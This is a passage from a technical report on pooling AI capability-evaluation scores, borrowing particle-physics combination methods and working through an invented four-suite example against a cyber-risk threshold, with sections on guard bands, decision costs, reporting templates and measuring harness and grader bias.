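Errors on errors moves the average towards the majority, which helps only if the measurements in the majority are independent. Suppose the measurements of 8, 9, 11 and 12 all share one systematic error. Together they then carry little more information than a single measurement, so the ordinary weighted average rises from 12.0 to 13.8. An analyst who used errors on errors without entering the shared bias would lower the estimate instead. Canonero and Cowan extend the method to correlated biases, and anyone applying it to AI suites should use that version.

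### The top-quark mass with an artificial outlier

Canonero and Cowan tried the method on their combination of 15 measurements of the top quark's mass, which gave 172.51 ± 0.33 GeV. They treated the size of one systematic error at a time as uncertain and increased its r. The combined mass never moved by more than 0.1 GeV. The largest source of error, which concerns the energy of jets from bottom quarks, widened the interval by about 10% when its r was around 0.5. The other sources made almost no difference.

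They then added a fictitious measurement of 174.5 GeV, with a statistical error of 0.4 and a systematic error of 0.5. This is about 2 GeV above the combined value, or 2.8 times the combined error of the two figures.

| Combination | Result (GeV) |
|---|---|
| Original 15 measurements | 172.51 ± 0.33 |
| With the outlier, allowances taken as exact | 172.91 ± 0.29 |
| With the outlier, its systematic error uncertain | Moves back towards 172.51; interval up to 25% wider |

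The second row shows a flaw in ordinary averaging. The new measurement conflicts with the others, yet the stated error falls from 0.33 to 0.29, because the formula treats any additional measurement as more information.

Canonero and Cowan suggest that analysts who lack the expert knowledge to choose r should show how the result changes as r increases. This would also be useful for capability estimates. If a model stays below the threshold when r is 0 but not when r for the harness is 0.5, the harness allowance needs better evidence before anyone relies on the result.

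### The muon's magnetic moment

The muon is a heavier relative of the electron. For years its measured magnetism disagreed with the theoretical prediction, and the statistical significance of the disagreement depended on how physicists treated the theoretical uncertainty. In the figures that Charles and colleagues used, the difference was 288 ± 63 (statistical) ± 49 (theoretical), in units of 10⁻¹¹. This was 2.7 standard deviations with the adaptive method, 3.6 with quadrature, 3.8 with Rfit and 4.0 with a fixed limit.

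By 2021 the difference had reached 4.2 standard deviations. Cowan calculated how much this significance depended on knowing the theoretical error accurately. It would fall to 3.1 if the error had an r of 0.3, and to 2.0 if r were 0.6.

The problem was in the inputs to the theoretical prediction. Most of the theoretical uncertainty comes from the effect of strongly interacting particles on the muon. Physicists can calculate the largest part of this effect either from measured rates of electron-positron collisions or by simulating the strong force on a computer. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) explains that a new collision measurement from the CMD-3 experiment had made the conflict among the collision-based results so severe that they could not be meaningfully combined.

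They used an average of the computer simulations, which had become precise to about 0.9%, rather than averaging the conflicting results with a large scale factor. This raised the predicted value sharply and reduced its difference from experiment to 38 ± 63, which is consistent with zero.

The 4.2 standard deviations corresponded to a difference of about 250 and assumed a theoretical error of 43. The difference later fell by more than 200, about five times that error. Whether the inputs were right mattered much more than the choice between 2.7 and 4.0 standard deviations, and none of the treatments could test that. The new prediction also did not settle which collision measurements are wrong. Aliberti and colleagues describe resolving that conflict as essential to future work.

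When suites of one type give badly conflicting results, evaluators can base their estimate on a second type of evidence while they investigate the conflict, if that evidence has different sources of bias and is precise enough.

### The mass of the W boson

In 2022 the CDF experiment published the most precise measurement of the W boson's mass, and its value was well above the others. Amoroso, Andari and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility and combination of world W-boson mass measurements*, tried to combine it with four other results.

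| Source | Mass (MeV) | Error (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| CDF | 80,433.5 | 9.4 |
| LEP | 80,376 | 33 |
| D0 | 80,375 | 23 |
| ATLAS | 80,370 | 19 |
| LHCb | 80,354 | 32 |

The group first checked whether differences in method explained the disagreement. The proton-collision experiments had used different models of how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum, and different software to simulate how W bosons are produced and decay. The group built simplified detector simulations, estimated how each published mass would change under a common model, and adjusted the masses accordingly. It also worked out which theoretical errors the experiments shared.

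The disagreement remained after these adjustments. Combining all the measurements gave 80,394.6 ± 11.5 MeV, but the probability of such poor agreement by chance was only 0.5%. The group then left out each measurement in turn. Without CDF, the probability rose to 91% and the average became 80,369.2 ± 13.3 MeV, which is 3.6 standard deviations below CDF's value. The group therefore disfavoured the combination that included CDF, but published both.

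It would have been much simpler to average the five published values as if they were independent and then apply the scale factor. The result is about 80,410 ± 15 MeV, with a scale factor of 2.1. None of the five measured values falls within that range. CDF gets 63% of the weight because its stated error is the smallest, although that error is one of the things in doubt.

Costello and Watts prefer to widen the uncertainty with random-effects pooling. They argue that small, unknown differences between experiments add variance that the standard average ignores. Once they include it, CDF's result no longer differs significantly from the other measurements or from the theoretical prediction.

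Their argument is a reasonable warning against overconfidence, but the extra variance has to be large. CDF's value is 76 MeV above the prediction they cite. To bring that gap below two standard errors, results from different experiments would have to vary by about 36 MeV, nearly four times CDF's stated error. Adding that much variance would make the conflict statistically unremarkable, but it would not explain why the results conflict.

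Leaving out CDF has a weakness too. Removing the most discrepant result from a small set nearly always makes the remaining set agree better, so the 91% is not independent evidence that CDF is wrong. The four remaining results could share an error. Amoroso and colleagues had reduced that risk by first making the measurements comparable and examining their shared errors.

### A rule for evaluations

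When capability suites disagree, the first step is to look for the cause. Evaluators can rerun a suite in a different harness or read the records of individual attempts within days. This gives them a large advantage over particle physicists, who cannot rebuild a collider to investigate a discrepancy.

The W boson group's procedure works well for capability suites too. The analyst checks that the suites estimate the same θ, adjusts the scores to a common budget and number of attempts, and then measures the remaining disagreement. These steps resolve some conflicts. For example, the gap between o3's two scores on the Virology Capabilities Test came from the question format, so the analyst should not apply a scale factor to those scores.

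If a conflict remains, the analyst can leave out one suite at a time to find which one causes it, then examine the attempts on that suite. METR corrected its estimate for GPT-5.4 after a review of this kind. Widening the range around the first figure would have left it centred on the wrong value.

If the search finds no cause, the analyst should widen the range. Porter's version of the scale factor, S, is the most practical choice for a handful of suites, as long as the analyst calculates S once from the original scores and publishes it. This version can only increase the allowances, so a low χ² never shrinks the part of the range that covers a shared harness. The errors-on-errors method is more useful for checking how much the conclusion depends on each allowance. If the scores fall into two distant clusters, the report should give both clusters as well as any average.

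Leaving out a suite requires a reason that would apply whatever its score had been. The Particle Data Group's reasons for excluding a result include a missing error estimate, questionable assumptions, and a lack of independence from other results. These reasons also apply to AI suites. The group also excludes results clearly inconsistent with more reliable ones, and admits that its criterion for reliability is sometimes quite subjective.

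That last reason is dangerous when the outlier is a high capability score. The Particle Data Group cites work by the physicist Barry Taylor, who found that it is not unusual for the main body of results to be wrong and the outlier right. This is more likely in capability testing, because weak elicitation lowers scores and many teams share the same weaknesses. If four teams had tested Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro with the SEAL harness and a fifth had used Claude Code, four scores would have clustered almost 10 points below the fifth. A rule that dropped outliers would have removed the only score close to what the model could do.

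A high score deserves the most careful checking, since leaked answers or a lenient grader could explain it as well as real capability could. If reviewers find such a fault, the analyst can correct the score or leave it out and say why. If they find none, the score stays in, and the upper end of the range should be at least as high as the score. The report should then give the pooled estimate with and without that score.

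## A worked example with four suites and a decision threshold

This example uses invented figures to show how one set of raw scores leads to a decision. Four suites estimate θ, the share of a fixed set of expert-level cyber tasks that a model can complete when well elicited. The developer will add safeguards if θ is 50% or more.

| Suite | Score (%) | σ | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 42 | 4 | 8 |
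| 3 | 35 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 41 | 5 | 6 |

The analyst has put the scores on one scale but has not corrected them for bias, because nobody has established its direction. Some treatments define t as the typical size of a bias, and others define it as the maximum size.

### The average and its errors

Each suite's weight is its value of 1/(σ² + t²), divided by the total for all four.

| Suite | σ² + t² | Weight | Weight × score | Weight × σ | Weight × t |
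|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 0.265 | 10.06 | 0.79 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.241 | 10.14 | 0.97 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 109 | 0.177 | 6.20 | 0.53 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 61 | 0.317 | 12.98 | 1.58 | 1.90 |

The weighted scores sum to a pooled estimate of 39.4. Chance errors combine in quadrature, so the statistical error is √(0.79² + 0.97² + 0.53² + 1.58²), or 2.1 points. The bias allowances in the last column combine to 3.9 points in quadrature, or 7.7 points if added linearly.

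Suite 4 gets the most weight even though it has the largest chance error, because its bias allowance is the smallest. With weights based on σ alone, it would get only 12%. The choice of weights hardly affects the estimate, which would be 38.1 with σ-based weights and 39.0 with equal ones, and it matters much less than the choice between 3.9 and 7.7.

### The ranges

The table gives the 95% range under each treatment. To avoid rounding errors, the calculations use 2.09 for the statistical error and 3.87 and 7.72 for the two combined allowances.

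| Treatment | Meaning of t | Margin | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random errors | Typical size | 1.96 × √(2.09² + 3.87²) = 8.6 | 30.8 to 48.0 |
| Hard bound, linear addition | Maximum | 7.72 + 1.645 × 2.09 = 11.2 | 28.2 to 50.5 |
| Fully shared Gaussian bias | Typical size | 1.96 × √(2.09² + 7.72²) = 15.7 | 23.7 to 55.1 |
| Downward bias only | Maximum | 3.4 below, 11.2 above | 36.0 to 50.5 |
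| Adaptive, joint limit | Typical size | 1.96 × 3.87 + 1.645 × 2.09 = 11.0 | 28.4 to 50.4 |

Only the range for independent random errors excludes the threshold of 50. Three of the others include it by half a point or less, which is too little to mean much when the allowances are guesses. With the weights unchanged, reducing every allowance by 7% would bring all three upper ends below 50. But the range for fully shared bias extends 5 points past the threshold.

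The adaptive range also depends on how much of their bias the suites share. The range in the table uses the joint limit that Charles and colleagues prefer and assumes the biases are unrelated. If the biases were fully shared, the range would run from 20.8 to 57.9.

An analyst has to decide whether t is a typical or a maximum bias before choosing a row. If t is typical, the hard bound is too narrow, and allowing biases up to twice t would widen it to 20.5 to 58.3. If t is a maximum and every value within it is equally likely, treating the biases as independent random errors gives a range of only 33.4 to 45.4.

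Working in log-odds changes little. The range for independent errors becomes 31.2 to 48.4, and the upper end of the hard bound rises from 50.5 to 51.0.

### If the biases can only be downward

If weak elicitation is the only important bias, each suite's bias lies between −t and zero. The analyst can then add half of each suite's allowance to its score and treat the other half as the maximum remaining bias in either direction. This raises the central estimate from 39.4 to 43.2 and gives the same range as in the table, 36.0 to 50.5.

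That range allows for an average shortfall of up to 7.7 points, and real shortfalls can be much larger. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, collects several examples. Other researchers raised a Meta model's score on one set of cyber tests from 5% to 100% with better elicitation. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, where METR had obtained 0.51, although Anthropic says the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Google DeepMind's model scored about 0.15 on an AI research test, and about 0.72 when it was allowed several attempts. Part of that last increase comes from a change in the target quantity, since succeeding at least once in several attempts is easier than succeeding in a single attempt.

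Stein-Perlman chose these cases because they were bad, so they don't show how large a shortfall typically is. But they do show that shortfalls of around 10.6 points happen, and in this example a shared shortfall of exactly 10.6 points would put the model at the threshold.

When the biases are downward, each suite's score also gives limits on θ. Without random error, θ would be at least the score and at most the score plus t. Moving each limit outward by 2.24σ allows for random error.

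| Suite | Lower limit (score − 2.24σ) | Upper limit (score + t + 2.24σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3 | 52.7 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 59.0 |
| 3 | 28.3 | 51.7 |
| 4 | 29.8 | 58.2 |

The range runs from the highest lower limit, 33.0, to the lowest upper limit, 51.7. The multiplier of 2.24 comes from dividing the 5% chance of error equally among the four suites, and it remains valid if their chance errors are correlated. The earlier formula, which assumes independent errors, gives 2.23. Without a margin for chance error, the range would be 42 to 45, which is far too narrow.

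The upper end comes from suite 3 alone, which has the lowest score and the largest allowance. If that score is low because of poor elicitation, 10 points may be too small a maximum. But removing suite 3 would raise the upper end only to 52.4, which comes from suite 1 with the slightly smaller margin needed for three suites.

### How much sharing brings 50 into the range

The Gaussian rows in the table of ranges assume that the bias correlation ρ is either 0 or 1. In between, if ρ is the same for every pair of suites, the variance of the pooled estimate is

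2.09² + 3.87² + ρ × (7.72² − 3.87²) = 19.3 + 44.7ρ.

The upper end reaches 50 when 1.96 standard errors equal the 10.6 points between the estimate and the threshold. The standard error must then be 5.42 points and the variance 29.3, so the break-even correlation is (29.3 − 19.3)/44.7, or about 0.22.

| ρ | Standard error | Upper end of 95% range | Probability that θ is above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
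| 0 | 4.4 | 48.0 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 48.9 | 1.5% |
| 0.22 | 5.4 | 50.0 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 52.0 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 8.0 | 55.1 | 9.2% |

The probabilities in the last column assume normal distributions and no prior information about θ.

A correlation of 0.22 is small. For a suite with a typical bias of 8 points, it corresponds to a common part of 3.8 points and a separate part of 7.0. In the earlier example of nine suites with a shared harness and similar graders, the correlation was 0.66. An analyst therefore needs positive evidence that the suites share very little bias before relying on the range that excludes 50.

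An analyst who cares only about the upper end could use a one-sided 95% limit, with a multiplier of 1.645. This raises the break-even correlation to 0.50, but the limit is still 52.5 if the biases are fully shared.

The result for independent errors is also sensitive to other inputs. If every allowance were 29% larger (about 10.3 instead of 8, for example), the upper end would reach 50 even without correlation. The upper end stays below 50 when any one suite is left out, but only just without suite 1 (49.9) or suite 3 (49.8).

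The threshold may be uncertain too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds in developers' published frameworks. OpenAI's High threshold for cyber risk describes what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Google DeepMind's refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Neither gives a success rate on a set of tasks, so someone has to translate the wording into a figure such as 50%.

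Anterola and colleagues propose a translation based on expected harm. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. Their parameter values are illustrative. Uncertainty in any of these values makes the resulting threshold uncertain too. In the four-suite example, an independent standard error of 3.2 points in the threshold would be enough to make the result for independent biases inconclusive.

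### What the suites' agreement shows

The four scores lie within 7 points of one another, although their typical biases are 6 to 10 points. With total errors of √(σ² + t²), χ² is the sum of these contributions:

| Suite | Distance from 39.4 | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4 | 0.03 |
| 2 | +2.6 | 0.09 |
| 3 | −4.4 | 0.18 |
| 4 | +1.6 | 0.04 |

The total is 0.33 on three degrees of freedom, where about 3 would be expected. Independent biases of the stated sizes would produce agreement this close only about 5% of the time.

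The biases may be small, or the suites may share them. The possibility of shared biases casts some doubt on the only treatment that excludes 50. If the biases were fully shared, χ² would average about 0.7, so a value of 0.33 would not be unusual.

The statistical errors alone give a χ² of 2.4, and chance would produce at least that much disagreement about half the time. Random-effects pooling would therefore estimate the variance between suites as zero and give a 95% range of 34.7 to 41.6. An analyst who used that range would clear the model with a margin of more than 8 points, solely because the scores agree.

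### Why the upper end matters

Many decisions compare the central estimate with the threshold. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an organisation accepts an AI system because its estimated risk score, 0.18, is below the approved threshold of 0.25. By the same reasoning, the developer would clear this model because its central estimate, 39.4, is below the threshold of 50.

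*Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026), a paper on factory quality control, explains that this rule approves a process about half the time when the true value is exactly at the limit, even with a very large sample. The paper's remedy is a safety margin proportional to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. That works for chance errors, but a margin for bias can't shrink toward zero as the sample grows.

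The table shows what effect different margins would have in the four-suite example if θ were exactly 50. In the last column, every suite is assumed to understate θ by its full allowance, which lowers the average by 7.7 points.

| Margin for | Clear the model if the average is below | Chance of clearing, no bias | Chance of clearing, full downward bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50% | Over 99.9% |
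| Chance errors only | 46.6 | 5% | 98% |
| Independent random biases | 41.4 | Under 0.1% | 33% |
| Bounded biases | 38.8 | Under 0.1% | 5% |
| Fully shared random biases | 34.3 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A margin that allows only for chance error gives almost no protection against a bias that the suites share. The margin for independent biases would still clear a third of such models.

Measurement scientists call such a margin a guard band. *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment* (JCGM, 2012), a guide from an international measurement committee, explains the reasoning. If the upper end of a 95% interval is below an upper limit, the probability that the item conforms is at least 95%. If the interval extends past the limit, the interval alone cannot settle whether it conforms. Comparing the threshold with the upper end of the range is therefore the same as requiring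 a margin.

The burden of proof can also be reversed. In one of JCGM's examples, police with a radar accurate to 2% want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a 100 km/h limit, so they act only on readings of about 107 or more. A developer applying the same standard to a dangerous capability would add safeguards only when the lower end of the range was above 50. This standard protects the accused driver, but with a dangerous capability it would leave the public exposed whenever the evidence was inconclusive.

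JCGM's guidance assumes that the analyst has already corrected for every significant systematic effect. In these four suites the uncorrected biases account for most of the range, so the protection depends on whether the allowances are large enough and whether the assumption about what the suites share is correct.

### Weighing a missed danger against a false alarm

The size of the margin should depend on how harmful each mistake would be. A missed danger means releasing a model above the threshold without the extra safeguards, while a false alarm means adding safeguards or delaying release when the model is below the threshold.

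If π is the probability that θ is above 50, clearing the model has an expected cost of π times the cost of a missed danger. Withholding clearance has an expected cost of (1 − π) times the cost of a false alarm. Clearing is the cheaper choice when

π ≤ c_alarm / (c_miss + c_alarm),

where c_alarm and c_miss are the two costs. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the same rule for approving factory processes, and describes guard bands as an approximation to it.

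| Cost of a missed danger, in false alarms | Highest acceptable π | Independent biases (π = 0.8%) | ρ = 0.5 (π = 5.0%) | Fully shared biases (π = 9.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| 15 | 6.3% | Clear | Clear | Do not clear |
| 50 | 2.0% | Clear | Do not clear | Do not clear |
| 200 | 0.5% | Do not clear | Do not clear | Do not clear |

If a missed danger is 5 times as bad as a false alarm, the model passes in every case, so the analyst need not investigate what the suites share. At 200 times, the model fails in every case. Between about 10 and 126 times, the decision depends on ρ. At 50 times, for example, the model passes only if ρ is below about 0.16.

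Severe harms probably justify a ratio well above 10, so the developer should not clear this model without good evidence that the suites' biases are nearly independent. Until it has that evidence, the developer can treat the model as having crossed the threshold and add the safeguards.

The bounded treatments don't provide the probability that the rule needs. With them, an analyst can only check whether the upper end is below the threshold, and at 50.5 it is not. The probabilities in the other treatments would change with prior information. JCGM points out that wrong decisions are more common when a factory often makes items close to the limit. Similarly, if the developer's previous model was already close to 50 and the new one is generally stronger, π should be higher than in the table.

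The developer can also reduce the harm from a missed danger by restricting access. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a public programming interface, less than 1 for restricted access and sometimes more than 1 for a model with downloadable weights. If a missed danger on a public interface is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, an exposure factor of 0.1 would make it only 5 times as bad and justify limited release under all three correlations. But they say the evidence on how much release conditions help is the weakest part of their model, so the factor needs its own uncertainty range.

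The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, requires signatories to apply a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and take account of possible under-elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments, but the chapter sets no figure. In this example, the estimate is 10.6 points below the threshold, and the required margin is 8.6 points if the biases are independent, 11.2 if they are bounded and 15.7 if they are fully shared.

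### A reporting template

Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that developers rarely explain why their results indicate safety or which results would change their minds. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask for both in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting checklist that Reed and colleagues applied to three model reports. To report fully, evaluators give the score ranges that would show a capability to be present or absent, and say whether they chose those ranges before running the test. In one of the checklist's sample answers, the evaluators register in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against the capability.

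The analyst should register the treatment of bias and the decision rule before seeing the scores. This is especially useful for a pooled estimate, because the analyst could otherwise choose whichever treatment gives the preferred answer. The registered cut-off for the pooled estimate should already include the margin for bias, so in this example it would be 38.8 or 34.3 instead of 50.

STREAM's summary checklist also includes uncertainty measures and the number of runs, but has no item for the size of each suite's bias or for what several suites share. OpenAI's advice to evaluators covers the evidence behind those figures, including the harness, the budget and the checks for reward hacking, refusals and leaked answers. If these details would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving them to an independent body, which then confirms in the published report that it has seen them.

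The report should also include the uncertainty calculated in more than one way, as Porter advises. The European Commission's chapter requires developers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. For a pooled estimate, that means naming the assumption that would change the decision if it were wrong. The template below is filled in for the four suites.

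| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target quantity and threshold | Share of the listed expert-level cyber tasks completed with strong elicitation; threshold 50% |
| Scores, with σ and t separate | 38 ± 3 ± 8; 42 ± 4 ± 8; 35 ± 3 ± 10; 41 ± 5 ± 6 |
| Meaning and sign of t | Typical size; sign not established |
| What the suites share | Not established; calculated for independent and fully shared biases |
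| Pooled estimate | 39.4 ± 2.1 (chance), with a bias allowance of 3.9 if independent or 7.7 if fully shared |
| 95% range under two treatments | 30.8 to 48.0 if independent; 23.7 to 55.1 if fully shared |
| Decision rule | Clear the model only if the upper end is below 50 in both ranges, or if there is good evidence for independence |
| Decision | Not cleared |
| Assumption that would change it | Evidence that the bias correlation is below 0.22, if the allowances are right |

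## Measuring the biases instead of guessing them

The decision in the four-suite example depended on bias allowances that the analyst had guessed. Theoretical physicists often can only guess, but evaluators can run the same model on the same tasks with a different harness or grader. The change in the score directly measures part of the bias listed in one row of the bias table.

### Crossing models, harnesses and graders

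A single swap gives weak evidence, because the difference may be due to chance or may hold for only one model. In a crossed design, every model runs in every harness several times. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores and resolving insurance denials on simulated hospital websites. It ran each combination three times, for 8,025 attempts in total, and kept the tasks, model files and one-hour time limit fixed.

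They write the average score of model m in harness h on run r as

y_mhr = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε_mhr.

Here μ is the overall average, α_m is how far the model's average lies above or below μ, and β_h is the same for the harness. The interaction γ_mh is what remains of a model-harness pair's average score after subtracting these three terms, and ε_mhr is noise between reruns. A made-up example without noise shows the arithmetic.

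| | Harness A | Harness B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 42 | 41 |
| Average | 45 | 51 | 48 |

The model effects are +7 and −7, and the harness effects are −3 and +3. If these effects simply added, model 1 would score 48 + 7 − 3 = 52 in harness A. It scored 50, so the interaction is −2. Squaring each effect and adding over the four cells gives 196 for the models, 36 for the harnesses and 16 for the interaction. Because every model ran in every harness, these add up to the total variation of 248, and the shares are 79%, 15% and 6%.

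Graders fit into the same scheme, and adding one takes little extra work because it can mark stored attempts. Evaluators should test every combination of grader and harness instead of changing one part at a time. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) show why in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, using a test in which agents download and clean trade records. The original harness handled retries, duplicates and submission by itself, and the original grader checked the format of the result but not the data. Two frontier models both scored 97.5, and a script with no AI scored 96.8.

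The researchers then tried both harnesses with both graders on seven models. Under the original harness, all seven models tied with either grader, so an evaluator who had swapped only the grader would have seen no differences between them. Clear differences appeared only when the models controlled the work and the grader compared their records with the true records.

Each repeated run also has to generate a new response. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that 99.8% of his repeat gradings were initially stored copies of earlier responses, which made the rerun noise look like zero.

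### How much the harness explains

Wang and colleagues calculated the shares separately for four groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Model | Harness | Interaction | Rerun noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Finding facts in long records | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Clinical data workflows | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Browser tasks | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
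| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

On average, the harness and its interaction with the model explain about a quarter of the variation. Noise accounts for most of the variation on the data workflows because the agents rarely succeeded at them.

Part of the harness effect comes from agents that never deliver an answer. On the calculation and fact-finding tasks, answer rates differed between harnesses by up to 54 points. On questions that every harness had answered, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of ten comparisons. An evaluator who records answer rates can therefore find much of this bias without running a crossed design.

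Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found that the harness mattered less in a much larger experiment, which tested eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. After they adjusted for the difficulty of each benchmark, the range across models was 45.1 points, 5.2 times the 8.7-point range across harnesses.

That ratio depends on which models are included. The eight models ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and the wider the range of models, the smaller any harness effect looks by comparison. In *MedicalHarness*, the harness explained less variation than the model on the fact-finding tasks when all five models were included, but more when only three were. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reported 7.8 times as much variation between harnesses as between models, for three frontier models of similar strength. An analyst pooling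 estimates for one model needs the harness effect in points, and 8.7 points is enough to move a score across a threshold.

The Harbor experiment also can't show how well each harness suits each model. Every model ran in only two harnesses, the shared Terminus-2 and one made by the model's developer, and the statistical model has no interaction term.

### Why a measured bias may not carry over to the next model

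In the made-up example, the interaction accounts for only 6% of the variation, yet harness A lowers model 1's score by ten points and model 2's by only two. An analyst who measured the gap on model 2 and used it to correct model 1 would leave eight of the ten points of bias uncorrected.

Real interactions can be much larger. The table compares two of the harnesses in *MedicalHarness* on the browser tasks.

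| Model | Codex | Claude Code | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B | 11% | 10% | +1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 42% | 47% | −5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 26% | −26 |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B | 4% | 1% | +3 |

GPT-OSS-120B used about 0.1 million tokens per attempt in Codex and 4.1 million in Claude Code, which suggests that it stopped early in Codex. The average difference across the four models is −7 points, but the differences have a standard deviation of 13 points, of which rerun noise explains only about 5. The best guess for a fifth model would therefore be a bias of −7 points, with an error of 13 × √(1 + 1/4), or about 15 points. That is a larger allowance for error than most analysts would have guessed without measuring the bias on other models.

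The pattern also appears outside medical tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested whether a harness's effect depends on the model, using GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. Letting each harness's effect vary by model improved a standard measure of fit from 5,958 to 5,891, where lower is better. That calculation did not fully converge, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

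The safest remedy is to run at least two harnesses on the model the decision is about. Results from older models can show which harnesses are worth trying and how widely their effects vary.

### Why more test items do not remove disagreement between graders

Anand splits the error in a model's average score by cause. For n_i items, n_g graders and n_r gradings of each answer by each grader, the variance is

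V_mi/n_i + V_mg/n_g + V_mig/(n_i n_g) + V_e/(n_i n_g n_r).

V_mi measures how much the model's relative performance varies from item to item. V_mg measures how much graders differ in how they treat the model, for example because one of them likes its style. V_mig measures how much graders disagree about the model's answers to particular items, and V_e is the noise between repeated gradings.

V_mg is divided only by the number of graders. With one grader, the variance cannot fall below V_mg, however many items the evaluator adds.

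Anand estimated these figures for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that graders marked from 0 to 5. V_mi was 0.286 and V_mig was 0.267, and his other results imply about 0.029 for V_mg and 0.1 for V_e. If an evaluator can collect 120 gradings, one grader on 120 items gives a standard error of 0.19 points, while four graders on 30 items give 0.14. A single grader on 1,200 items would still give 0.17. Anand's search also found that four graders on 30 items was the best use of 120 gradings.

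His nine graders included an outdated one and a deliberately weak one. With six current models as graders, the disagreement was smaller, but MT-Bench still required five of them to reach the usual standard of reliability with 30 items. The formula also assumes that the graders' preferences are unrelated. If graders share some preferences, n_g should be closer to the effective number of independent graders than to the actual count.

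The formula understates the uncertainty when a score is compared with a fixed safety threshold. It describes comparisons between models, where a grader's leniency cancels out if it is the same for all of them. With a fixed threshold, that leniency biases the score, so the analyst has to add its variance, also divided by the number of graders. Anand found that graders agreed much more when they chose the better of two answers, but whichever system they saw first won 8.6 percentage points more often. These choices also give no absolute score to compare with a threshold.

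### Dividing a budget between items, graders and harnesses

Agent tests add the cost of the attempts themselves. Suppose an evaluator has $2,400, each attempt costs $9 and each grading costs $1. The model succeeds about 40% of the time. The typical biases are 6 points for a harness and 4 for a grader, and the biases of different harnesses and graders are unrelated and equally likely to be positive or negative. With illustrative values for the other terms, the variance in squared percentage points is

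900/n_i + 1,500/(n_i n_h) + 36/n_h + 16/n_g,

where n_h is the number of harnesses. The first term comes from the choice of tasks and the second from rerun noise.

| Harnesses | Graders | Tasks | Total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 240 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 200 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 120 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 100 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 50 | 6.3 |

Adding a second harness and two more graders reduces the error more than the 140 tasks they replace would. Even with ten times the money, running 2,400 tasks with one harness and one grader would leave an error of 7.3 points. Going from two harnesses to four doesn't reduce the error further here, because 50 tasks are too few. In practice, each new harness also takes time to connect properly.

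If every harness can only understate θ, the second harness is instead useful because it may score higher, which would raise the lower limit on θ.

### Correcting a grader from a hand-labelled sample

Evaluators can measure a grader's bias more directly than a harness's, because people can check its decisions. The earlier formula for a grader's reported rate was πη + (1 − π)φ, where π is the true success rate, η is the grader's true-positive rate and φ is its false-positive rate. Solving it for π gives

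π = (observed rate − φ) / (η − φ).

If a grader passes 85% of real successes and 5% of failures, and passes 38% of all attempts, the corrected success rate is (0.38 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05), or 41%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The evaluator knows η and φ only from a sample that people have labelled, so errors in the rates carry through to the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of attempts, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of labelled successes and failures, it is

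[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² φ(1 − φ)/m₀ + π² η(1 − η)/m₁] / (η − φ)².

With 500 attempts, the corrected 41% would have a standard error of 2.7 points if the rates were known exactly. The error would be 3.6 points if the rates were estimated from 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, and 6.1 points with 20 of each. Running more attempts reduces only the 2.7-point part, so with 20 labels of each kind the error would stay above 5 points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then labelling more of whichever kind adds more to the error.

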